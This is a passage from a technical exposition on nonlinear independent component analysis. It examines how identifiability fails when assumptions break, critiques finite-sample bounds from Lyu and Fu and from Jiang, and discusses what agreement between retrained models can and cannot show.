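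| Variance of s₁ at u₁ | First recovered coordinate | Second recovered coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | s₁ − 0.26s₂ | s₂ + 0.07s₁ |
| 1.2 | s₁ − 0.70s₂ | s₂ + 0.59s₁ |

The same weak correlation causes much larger errors when u has little effect on the sources. A third value of u would usually make the mistake detectable, because one matrix cannot in general remove the correlation at all three values. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Träuble and colleagues showing that disentanglement methods based on independence are not robust to correlated factors.

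### Too little variability and unaffected sources

The proof for iVAE shows what remains when u changes the sources in too few ways. Let T(s) list the sufficient statistics of all the sources, and let L contain one column for each value of u after the first, listing how much the weights of these statistics have changed. Before its last step, the proof has established that

Lᵀ T(s) = L̃ᵀ T̃(y) + b,

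where y denotes the sources of a second model with the same data distribution, the tildes mark its weights and statistics, and b is constant. If L is invertible, we can solve for every statistic. If it has only r linearly independent columns, this equation gives us only r weighted sums of the statistics.

Consider three Gaussian sources with mean zero. The variances of the first two are always equal, and the variance of the third changes separately. The weighted sums are then s₁² + s₂² and s₃². The argument that separated squared sources in iVAE still recovers s₃ by itself, but the other two can rotate by an angle that depends on s₃:

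y₁ = s₁ cos s₃ − s₂ sin s₃ and y₂ = s₁ sin s₃ + s₂ cos s₃.

Suppose three sources are independent at every u, and s₁ and s₂ are zero-mean Gaussians with equal variances. Let y₁ and y₂ be the result of rotating s₁ and s₂ by an angle that depends on s₃. For any given s₃, the rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so y₁, y₂ and s₃ are also independent at every u. But y₁ depends on all three sources, so the two Gaussian sources can be mixed with s₃ as well as with each other.

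A source that u does not affect drops out of the comparison between values of u. If the variability assumption holds for the other sources, the proof for contrastive learning still shows that each of them is recovered. When only one source is unaffected, independence determines that source too. Suppose y₁ is a function of s₁, and y₂ might depend on both s₁ and the unaffected source s₂. For any fixed s₁, y₂ must either rise or fall with s₂, and independence requires y₂ to have the same distribution for every s₁. The percentile of y₂ therefore always equals the percentile of s₂, or always equals its complement, so y₂ is a function of s₂ alone. One unaffected source therefore causes no problem, much as linear ICA tolerates one Gaussian source. Two unaffected sources can mix with each other by Darmois's construction, in a way that may depend on the other sources, as in the rotation above.

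In practice, variability is more often weak than absent. Khemakhem and colleagues give an example with two sources whose weights are u and u². L is invertible both for u = 1, 2 and 3 and for u = 1, 1.1 and 1.2, so the theorem applies equally to both cases. But an error of 0.01 in each difference of log densities can lead to an error of up to 0.055 in the first statistic in the first case, and up to 3.25 in the second.

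### A wrong number of sources and non-invertible mixing

Without noise, the data determine the number of sources if the decoder is smooth and one-to-one, because two sources trace out a surface and three fill a solid region. Ordinary decoders need not be one-to-one, so they can fit the data exactly with too many sources. Suppose a Gaussian source has variance 2v(u). A decoder that adds two independent Gaussian coordinates, each with variance v(u), produces the same data, but each coordinate has a correlation of only 0.71 with the source. Because x depends only on the sum, both posteriors stay wide even without noise, which is a warning sign.

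A model with too few coordinates cannot represent every source. If the missing source is independent over time and its effect is added to the measurements, structured nonlinear ICA can treat it as noise and still recover the others. Otherwise the model can't fit the data exactly, and how the available coordinates blend the sources depends on the training criterion. Hälvä and colleagues used five components for the brain recordings to compare their results fairly with earlier work, so five is not an estimate of the number of sources in them.

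Non-invertible mixing destroys information about individual samples. Let x₁ = s₁² and x₂ = s₂, where s₁ can be positive or negative. An invertible model can fit these data perfectly with s₁² as its first source. The recovered source then doesn't even preserve which values lie between others, since −2, 0 and 2 become 4, 0 and 4. A model that allows for the lost sign would give a posterior for s₁ with two peaks, at −2 and 2, when x₁ = 4. If the peaks are equally probable, the mean is 0 and any number between them is a median, so neither summary shows that s₁ was −2 or 2. Similarly, when there are more sources than measurements, many combinations of source values fit each observation, with or without noise.

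### Mixing that is almost an isometry

Real mixtures rarely satisfy an assumption exactly, so a useful theorem should still hold approximately when its assumption is slightly wrong. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, proved such a result for mixing functions that almost preserve small distances. For d sources and d measurements, they measure the departure from an isometry by

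Θ_p(f)ᵖ = ∫ [dist(J(s), SO(d))ᵖ + dist(J(s)⁻¹, SO(d))ᵖ] ds.

Here J is the Jacobian of f, SO(d) is the set of rotations, and the exponent p is greater than 1. The function dist gives the distance from a matrix to the nearest rotation, computed from the squared differences between their entries. If f stretches one of two directions by 10% everywhere, the two distances are 0.1 and about 0.09 at every point. The definition extends to cases with more measurements than sources.

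The analyst first chooses, from all models that fit the data, the one whose unmixing function is closest to an isometry, and then applies linear ICA to its coordinates. For sufficiently small Θ_p(f), the resulting estimate ŝ satisfies

MCC(ŝ, s) ≥ 1 − C Θ_p(f)².

The MCC falls short of a perfect score by at most a constant C times the squared departure from an isometry, so halving the departure cuts this bound to a quarter. C depends on the source distributions, among other things, but not on f. The sources must be independent and non-Gaussian, with a bounded, connected support on which their density stays between two positive numbers, and linear ICA's criterion must be able to detect each source.

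The first part of the proof uses a theorem from the study of elastic materials. If the Jacobian of a function is close to a rotation at every point, even if the rotation differs between points, then the whole function is close to a single rotation plus a shift. Choosing the most nearly isometric model therefore leaves x = As + ηh(s), a linear mixture with a small nonlinear remainder. In the second part, Buchholz and Schölkopf show that linear ICA still works on such data, with an MCC of at least 1 minus a constant times η². The square arises because adding an uncorrelated error of standard deviation η to a source with unit variance lowers the correlation to 1/√(1 + η²), which is 0.995 for η = 0.1 and 0.981 for η = 0.2.

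The result describes how the error shrinks, but users can't calculate the size of the error from it because nobody has a value for C. Buchholz and Schölkopf acknowledge that finding the most nearly isometric model is difficult in practice, and the bound covers only that model. If f may deviate from an isometry at all, arbitrarily distorted models fit the same data, so no bound could apply to all of them.

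Other identifiability theorems do not degrade gradually. If the mixing function is piecewise linear and the sources are Gaussian, the data determine the sources up to a linear transformation. But piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, including a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the centre, which leaves a two-dimensional standard Gaussian distribution unchanged. Buchholz and Schölkopf generated data with a piecewise linear approximation of such a rotation and started a variational autoencoder at the true solution. Training moved it from there to a simple orthogonal transformation of the data, because the difference between the two models' data distributions was too small to outweigh the network's bias toward simple functions.

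### Near-agreement between trained models

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* gives a bound for the disagreement between two perfectly trained models. It calls a representation nearly identifiable up to a class if some transformation in that class brings any two such models within a distance ε of each other at almost every observation. Suppose that all trained models produce the same outputs and that the decoder changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. The learned coordinates then agree up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with

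ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ do not depend on L. The square root is about 0.46 for L = 0.1 and 0.14 for L = 0.01, so making the decoder ten times closer to an isometry reduces the bound only by a factor of about three. Linear ICA can then remove the remaining rotation, apart from order and signs, with an error of at most Kε + K′ε² for some constants K and K′.

The paper measured the disagreement between independently trained models as a fraction of the diameter of the latent space.

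| Model | Best reordering | After linear ICA | Best rotation, with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 |
| Masked autoencoder (best case) | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 |

Finding the best rotation requires paired representations from both models, whereas ICA analyses each model separately. ICA closed between 25% and 59% of the gap, so substantial disagreement remained. According to the paper, the condition on L is difficult to test, so these figures don't verify the bound. Small autoencoders for handwritten digits provide better evidence. Their activation function limited how much the decoder could distort distances, and less distortion was associated with closer agreement.

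For the recovered sources to match the true ones, the true mixing must also nearly preserve distances, the true sources must be independent and non-Gaussian, and the model must reconstruct the data perfectly. The paper's example of a suitable process is an image of a white square that moves sideways. Each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so distances in the image match distances in position. If the size of the square also varies, a step changes more pixels for a large square than for a small one, so the mixing no longer preserves distances.

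### Nearly equal distributions with different representations

All identifiability theorems start from two models with exactly the same distribution, but training only makes distributions similar. Nielsen and colleagues show that this difference matters for classifiers and language models that give label y a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is a vector representing the input x and g(y) is a vector representing the label. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities and their vectors are sufficiently varied, their representations differ only by an invertible linear map.

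Nielsen and colleagues construct two models to show that nearly equal distributions do not guarantee linearly related representations. In the first, all label vectors have the same length ρ, and each input's vector is closest in angle to that of its most probable label. They form the second by exchanging the label vectors among the labels and moving each cluster of inputs with its label. Every input has the same most probable label in both models, but the clusters have different neighbours, and for some exchanges no linear map converts one arrangement into the other. As ρ grows, the most probable label receives nearly all the probability in both models, so differences between the other labels hardly affect the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

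| Length ρ | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Mean canonical correlation | Log-likelihood variance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.3171 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

The mean canonical correlation is 1 if the representations are linear transformations of each other, but here it stays close to 0. The last column shows a distance that Nielsen and colleagues designed to avoid the problem. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so it also reflects differences between very improbable labels. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is their number of dimensions.

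They also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55, so equal performance does not imply equal representations. The divergence between the models was about 1.1, which is not small, so the runs don't illustrate the theorem itself. Their log-likelihood variance distance was about 1.55, far too large for the new bound to be informative. In simulations, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations.

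The classifier in time-contrastive learning has the same form, with time segments as labels. The construction is a problem mainly when segments are easy to tell apart, because only then can most labels have negligible probability. This fits the earlier experiment, in which time-contrastive learning classified segments accurately from one measurement but failed to find the sources.

A version of the problem also affects nonlinear ICA directly. In the earlier example, the sources are two waiting times, and the false alternatives are their total and the second source's share of it. If u lowers the mean of the second waiting time from 1 to 0.91 and leaves the first unchanged, the false sources become dependent, which in theory rules them out. But the best model that treats them as independent still fits almost perfectly, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only about 0.0008 from the true distribution,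 even though both of its coordinates mix the sources.

### Larger classes and larger errors

A failed assumption makes the sources more ambiguous if a model can fit the data exactly even though its sources differ from the true ones by more than order, sign and elementwise transformations. More data of the same kind can't resolve this ambiguity. Other failures don't add ambiguity, but they add error to the estimates or prevent any model from fitting exactly, which a careful analyst may notice.

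| Failure | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Noise with a known distribution, or unknown noise that meets the three conditions | Same class, with error in each sample |
| Other unknown noise | Larger class if part of the signal can pass for noise |
| Dependence that one fixed function removes at every u | Class of the usual size, but around the wrong variables |
| Dependence that no fixed function removes | No exact fit, with errors that grow as the effect of u weakens |
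| Weak but sufficient variability | Same class, with magnified errors |
| Insufficient variability | Larger class in general |
| One source unaffected by u | Same class |
| Several sources unaffected by u | Larger class |
| Too many coordinates and a decoder that is not one-to-one | Larger class, because sources can split |
| Too few coordinates | No exact fit, unless the missing source can pass for noise |
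| Non-invertible mixing | Larger class, and lost information in each sample |
| Almost isometric mixing instead of isometric | Much larger class, but small error for the most nearly isometric model |

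## Finite data and imperfect training

The theorems on contrastive learning assume that the network has unlimited training data, can represent any function and has reached the lowest possible loss. Hyvärinen and Morioka state the first two assumptions just before they equate the classifier's probabilities with the true ones. No real analysis meets these conditions, and the theorems don't specify how many observations are enough to approximate them.

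No single number of observations is enough for every problem. In the earlier example of the two waiting times, where the auxiliary variable u lowers the second mean from 1 to 0.91, the false sources (the total and the share) fit almost as well as the true ones. Each observation at the changed value of u adds about 0.0008 on average to the log-likelihood advantage of the true sources. After 1,000 such observations the expected advantage is 0.8, a likelihood ratio of about 2. After 10,000 it is 8, a ratio of about 3,000. Halving the change in the rate would cut the gain per observation to about a quarter, so the analyst would need about four times as many observations for the same advantage.

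A network that can represent any function also causes problems when the data are finite. Suppose it learns to tell N true pairs of x and u from N shuffled ones, and its features are the raw measurements. No two observations have the same x₁, so the network can store the correct u for each value of x₁, then give that u a huge positive score and all others a huge negative one. Its training loss is then lower than that of the true density ratio, although it has not separated the sources. A perfect fit to a finite sample therefore places no restriction on the features. Hyvärinen and Morioka penalized large weights in their simulations to avoid overfitting, so they were not seeking the best possible fit to the training data.

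### Three kinds of error

Let r* be the score that an ideal classifier would compute, and let L(r) be the average loss of a score r on new data. Among the functions that the network can represent, let r₁ have the lowest loss on new data and r₂ the lowest loss on the training sample. If training actually ends at r₃, then

L(r₃) − L(r*) = [L(r₁) − L(r*)] + [L(r₂) − L(r₁)] + [L(r₃) − L(r₂)].

The three brackets are the approximation error, the sampling error and the optimization error. If the losses of r*, r₁, r₂ and r₃ are 0.50, 0.52, 0.57 and 0.60, the errors are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03. More data mainly reduces the sampling error. A larger network reduces the approximation error but can increase the sampling error. The optimization error can be negative, because a network that stops training early may do better on new data than the one that fits the sample best.

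In this example, an analyst could estimate the 0.60 from held-out data but would not know the 0.50, which depends on the unknown densities. Even a small excess loss would not guarantee accurate sources, because Nielsen and colleagues showed that models with nearly equal distributions can have very different representations. A finite-sample theorem must therefore also bound the error in the coordinates in terms of the excess loss.

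### The first finite-sample bound

Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, gave what they believe is the first such theorem for generalized contrastive learning, the method that uses true and shuffled pairs. Let v be the function that converts the learned coordinates y into the true sources. The theorem bounds the mixed second derivatives of v, ∂²vᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ, averaged over the data. Its main assumptions are:

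1. The N observations are independent and bounded, and the sources satisfy the variability assumption.
2. The network's weights are bounded and its features are an invertible function of x.
3. Training finds the lowest possible loss on the sample.
4. The approximation error is at most ν.
5. The difference between the learned and ideal scores has bounded fourth derivatives.

The third assumption sets the optimization error to zero, so the bound covers only the other two.

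The proof starts from a standard result that bounds the excess loss by ν plus a term proportional to N^(−1/2). Because the logistic loss is curved, a small excess loss implies a small mean squared error in the score. If ν is zero, the typical score error e shrinks as N^(−1/4).

The infinite-data proof uses derivatives of the score, but two functions can be close while their derivatives differ greatly. Lyu and Fu therefore estimate each mixed derivative from the score at four points around an observation. With a step of size δ, the error of this estimate is roughly e/δ² + Cδ², where C comes from the fifth assumption. A small δ magnifies the score error e, while a large δ makes the approximation less accurate. With the best δ, the total error is proportional to √e, which shrinks as N^(−1/8). Finally, they solve the linear equations of the infinite-data proof, whose right-hand sides are now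 small instead of zero. When variability is weak, these equations are nearly redundant, which magnifies the error.

According to the published theorem, the average squared size of the mixed derivatives shrinks as N^(−1/4), down to a floor set by ν. However, the proof bounds only their average size, by a multiple of N^(−1/8). This result is weaker because rare large errors can make the average of the squares much larger than the square of the average. At the proven rate, halving the bound requires 256 times as much data.

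The theorem also relies on a quantity that doesn't guarantee separation. Lyu and Fu argue that the sources are separated if all mixed second derivatives are zero, but these derivatives are zero for s₁ = y₁ + y₂ and s₂ = y₁ − y₂, where each source depends on both coordinates. However, the proof also bounds the products (∂vᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂vᵢ/∂yₖ), which are 1 and −1 in this example and are all zero only when each source depends on a single coordinate. The result therefore still holds as a bound on these products.

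The size of a product still depends on arbitrary units, so recording a source in units ten times as large divides its products by 100 without improving the separation. The theorem's bound also contains a factor of about e^(α/2), where α is the largest score the network can produce. For α = 20 this factor is about 22,000, whereas a million observations reduce the bound by a factor of only 32. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how the error depends on N, ν and variability than of its size.

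More data and larger networks don't always bring ν to zero. If the sources are dependent without conditioning on u, ν stays positive unless the score includes a free function of x.

Lyu and Fu tested the trade-off between approximation and sampling error on two simulated sources in five time segments, the fewest the variability assumption allows. They measured recovery by mutual information, which does not depend on the elementwise functions. With 5,000 or 10,000 observations, recovery improved as they widened the hidden layers from 4 to 64 units, and then declined. When u was a second, noisy view of the same sources, the decline began at 128 units for 5,000 observations and at 256 for 10,000, as one would expect if more data can support a larger network.

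They also trained on 12,000 recordings of electrical brain activity and used five learned features to predict whether a person's eyes were open. The prediction error fell as the network grew, but rose again above 128 units. None of these experiments tests the rate, because two sample sizes are too few to measure it. The networks also used ReLU units, which lack the fourth derivatives the theorem requires.

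Other finite-sample results concern more restricted problems. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) studies a method that finds strongly correlated functions of two views of the same data. For certain source distributions, the method recovers the sources up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). The paper also proves that a regularized estimate from finite data converges to the infinite-data solution. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) give explicit guarantees for sources that influence one another and pass through a mixing matrix. They describe finite-sample bounds as less well understood than identifiability.

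### A claimed formula for the sample size

Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, claims a much better result. To achieve an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the required number of observations n supposedly grows as

(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ).

Here d is the number of sources, and ε is 1 minus the MCC. The diversity Δ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source distributions at two values of u. Jiang claims that halving the error would take four times as much data and that no method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor, but the proofs do not support either claim.

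Jiang's target allows only reordering, scaling and sign flips, but the theorem the paper cites for contrastive learning allows any invertible function of each source. The network in the earlier example, which returns s + s³, therefore achieves perfect recovery under the theorem, but its error against Jiang's target stays near 0.34 however large n becomes.

A positive Δ is also a much weaker condition than the variability assumption. If the means of both waiting times fall together from 1 to 1/2, Δ is about 0.39 and the formula gives a finite sample size. But in this case, even unlimited data cannot rule out the total and the share as the sources.

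Both problems come from the same lemma, which Jiang asserts without deriving. Under this lemma, the loss curves upwards by at least Δ in every direction around the true solution. But in the cited method, the classifier can compensate for a change from s to s + s³, so the loss does not change in that direction.

The proof of the rate has a separate gap. An intermediate inequality bounds the excess loss by terms that include one proportional to √(d/n), but the final line contains only d/n. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, these are 0.03 and 0.001. If we keep the larger term and accept the rest of the proof, the required sample size grows as d/(ε⁴Δ²). Halving the error then takes 16 times as much data, which is the scaling that Jiang set out to avoid.

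To show that no method can do better, Jiang constructs problems that differ only in whether u raises or lowers each source's mean. Confusing these problems may give some sources the wrong sign, but the MCC ignores signs. The sources in the construction are also Gaussians of constant variance, which remain ambiguous up to a rotation if only their means change. Jiang adds the factor 1/ε² by referring to standard results on parameter estimation, without showing that they apply.

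In the experiments, reaching an error of 0.10 required exactly 500d samples for d = 10, 20, 30 and 50 sources. With 20 sources, the required sample size fell from 25,000 at Δ = 0.5 to 2,500 at Δ = 5. These results match the claimed dependence on d and Δ, but they conflict with other results in the paper.

| Setting | One experiment | Another experiment |
|---|---|---|
| d = 10, Δ = 1, n = 5,000 | Error of 0.10 | Error of 0.53 to 0.65, depending on training length |
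| d = 20, Δ = 1, error of 0.10 | n = 10,000 | n = 12,000 |

The second discrepancy could come from how the search rounds its answer. The first is too large for that, since the standard deviations across five random seeds were only 0.01 to 0.03.

The predicted dependence on ε matched the results worst. Jiang trained networks on 500 to 10,000 observations in 15 configurations and fitted the error to a power of n. The theory predicts an exponent of −0.5, and the best result was −0.0014. Over that range of n, the predicted exponent would lower the error by 78%, and the measured one by 0.4%. The best of 15 exponents could easily fall slightly below zero even if more data did not help, so the negative sign is weak support for Jiang's conclusion that the theory is right about the direction.

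Jiang attributes the gap to optimization. In the main test of this explanation, training started near the true solution, but the error fell only from 0.58 to 0.51 as n rose from 500 to 10,000, while the predicted rate would have reduced it to 0.13. If the only difficulty were finding the solution, networks that started near it should have stayed there and had a small error.

A simpler explanation is that the data did not determine the sources. The experiment on precision used ten sources and only five values of u. The variability assumption requires 21 values, and even the theorems for the simplest source distributions require 11. The trained networks in the first row of the table also scored only 0.35 to 0.47 in the second experiment. A random rotation of ten uncorrelated sources would score about 0.61 on average, because Jiang's version of the MCC lets several coordinates match the same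 source. Jiang's advice to collect 500d/Δ observations for an error of 0.10 is therefore not a safe basis for planning a study.

### Percentiles from a finite sample

Even perfect unmixing leaves some sampling error when the analyst converts a coordinate to percentiles, because the reference sample is finite. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest gap between the estimated and true percentiles, written as fractions, over all values at once. For n independent observations,

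P(largest gap > t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40/(2n)). For n = 10,000 this is 0.0136, so with 95% confidence every estimated percentile is within about 1.4 points of the true one. If waiting times have a mean of 1, a waiting time of 1 is at the 63.2nd percentile, and the estimate should lie between 61.8 and 64.6. The inequality holds for any distribution, so it doesn't matter which increasing function the method applied to the source. A margin of 1 point takes about 18,400 observations, and a margin of 0.1 points takes about 1.8 million.

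Consecutive moments in a recording are usually not independent, so these numbers can be too optimistic. In a Gaussian series with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring values, the standard error of the estimated percentile at the median is about 2.5 times as large as for independent draws. The 95% margin of error there is about 1 percentile point with 10,000 independent observations and about 2.5 points with 10,000 observations from such a series.

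Two labs that recover the source perfectly from the same sample will rank the observations identically, except that one ranking may be reversed. They will therefore report the same percentiles with the same errors, so comparing their results won't reveal those errors.

### Agreement between retrained models

Disagreement between training runs is more informative than agreement. Suppose that after matching order and direction, one run puts an observation at the 60th percentile of a source and another puts it at the 70th. At least one of them must be wrong by 5 percentile points or more. If both put it at the 60th, both could be right, or both could be wrong by the same amount.

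What a comparison can detect depends on what differs between the runs.

| What changes between runs | What disagreement can reveal |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Optimization error, or several solutions that fit equally well |
| Seed and data sample | Sampling error as well |
| Seed, sample and type of network | Approximation error as well |

Analysts often retrain a model with only the seed changed. If the runs agree, the result does not depend much on the random starting point. This check is useful because a coordinate that changes from run to run is a poor basis for interpretation. But it can't establish identifiability, since the training procedure may lead every run to the same one of many equally good solutions. The same limit applies to the earlier retraining experiments on geodesic distances.

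Runs can also agree on a result without having recovered the sources. In their experiment on brain recordings, Hyvärinen and Morioka repeated the training ten times from different initial values and reported the average classification accuracy with its standard error. A small standard error would show that the accuracy is repeatable, but the ten runs could reach the same accuracy with different linear mixtures of the same features. In Jiang's training-length experiment, different seeds also gave similar scores, although recovery was poor.

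Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional*, provide a clear example of repeatable errors. They simulated three 33 × 33 pixel source images whose bright pixels formed the patterns "1", "2 2" and "3 3 3". They ran 90 trials, each with 50 noisy mixtures, using their own neural network, DDICA, and 11 linear methods. The table shows some of the average correlations with the true images, with standard deviations across trials. A deterministic method returns the same output given the same data and settings.

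| Method | Deterministic? | Similarity to the true sources |
|---|---|---|
| DDICA | Yes | 0.89 ± 0.01 |
| Simbec | Yes | 0.84 ± 0.01 |
| Infomax | No | 0.84 ± 0.01 |
| Erica | Yes | 0.77 ± 0.09 |
| Radical ICA | Yes | 0.74 ± 0.03 |
| Amuse | Yes | 0.69 ± 0.10 |

Amuse would give the same answer every time it was run on any one of these data sets, yet its average similarity is only 0.69. Infomax is more accurate, although its answers can vary between runs on the same data. Even DDICA falls short of a perfect score by 11 times its standard deviation across trials. Noise probably explains part of that shortfall, but judging DDICA by its small standard deviation alone would overstate its accuracy.

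DDICA also looks for independent outputs without using an auxiliary variable, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that independence alone does not uniquely determine the sources of a nonlinear mixture. DDICA's good score in this simulation therefore does not guarantee similar recovery from other mixtures.

Agreement between runs is more convincing when the data and the network vary as well as the seed, but it still doesn't test assumptions that all the runs share. In the earlier example of birds that sing louder when traffic is loud, the models could agree more closely as the recordings grew longer without any of them recovering the birdsong itself.
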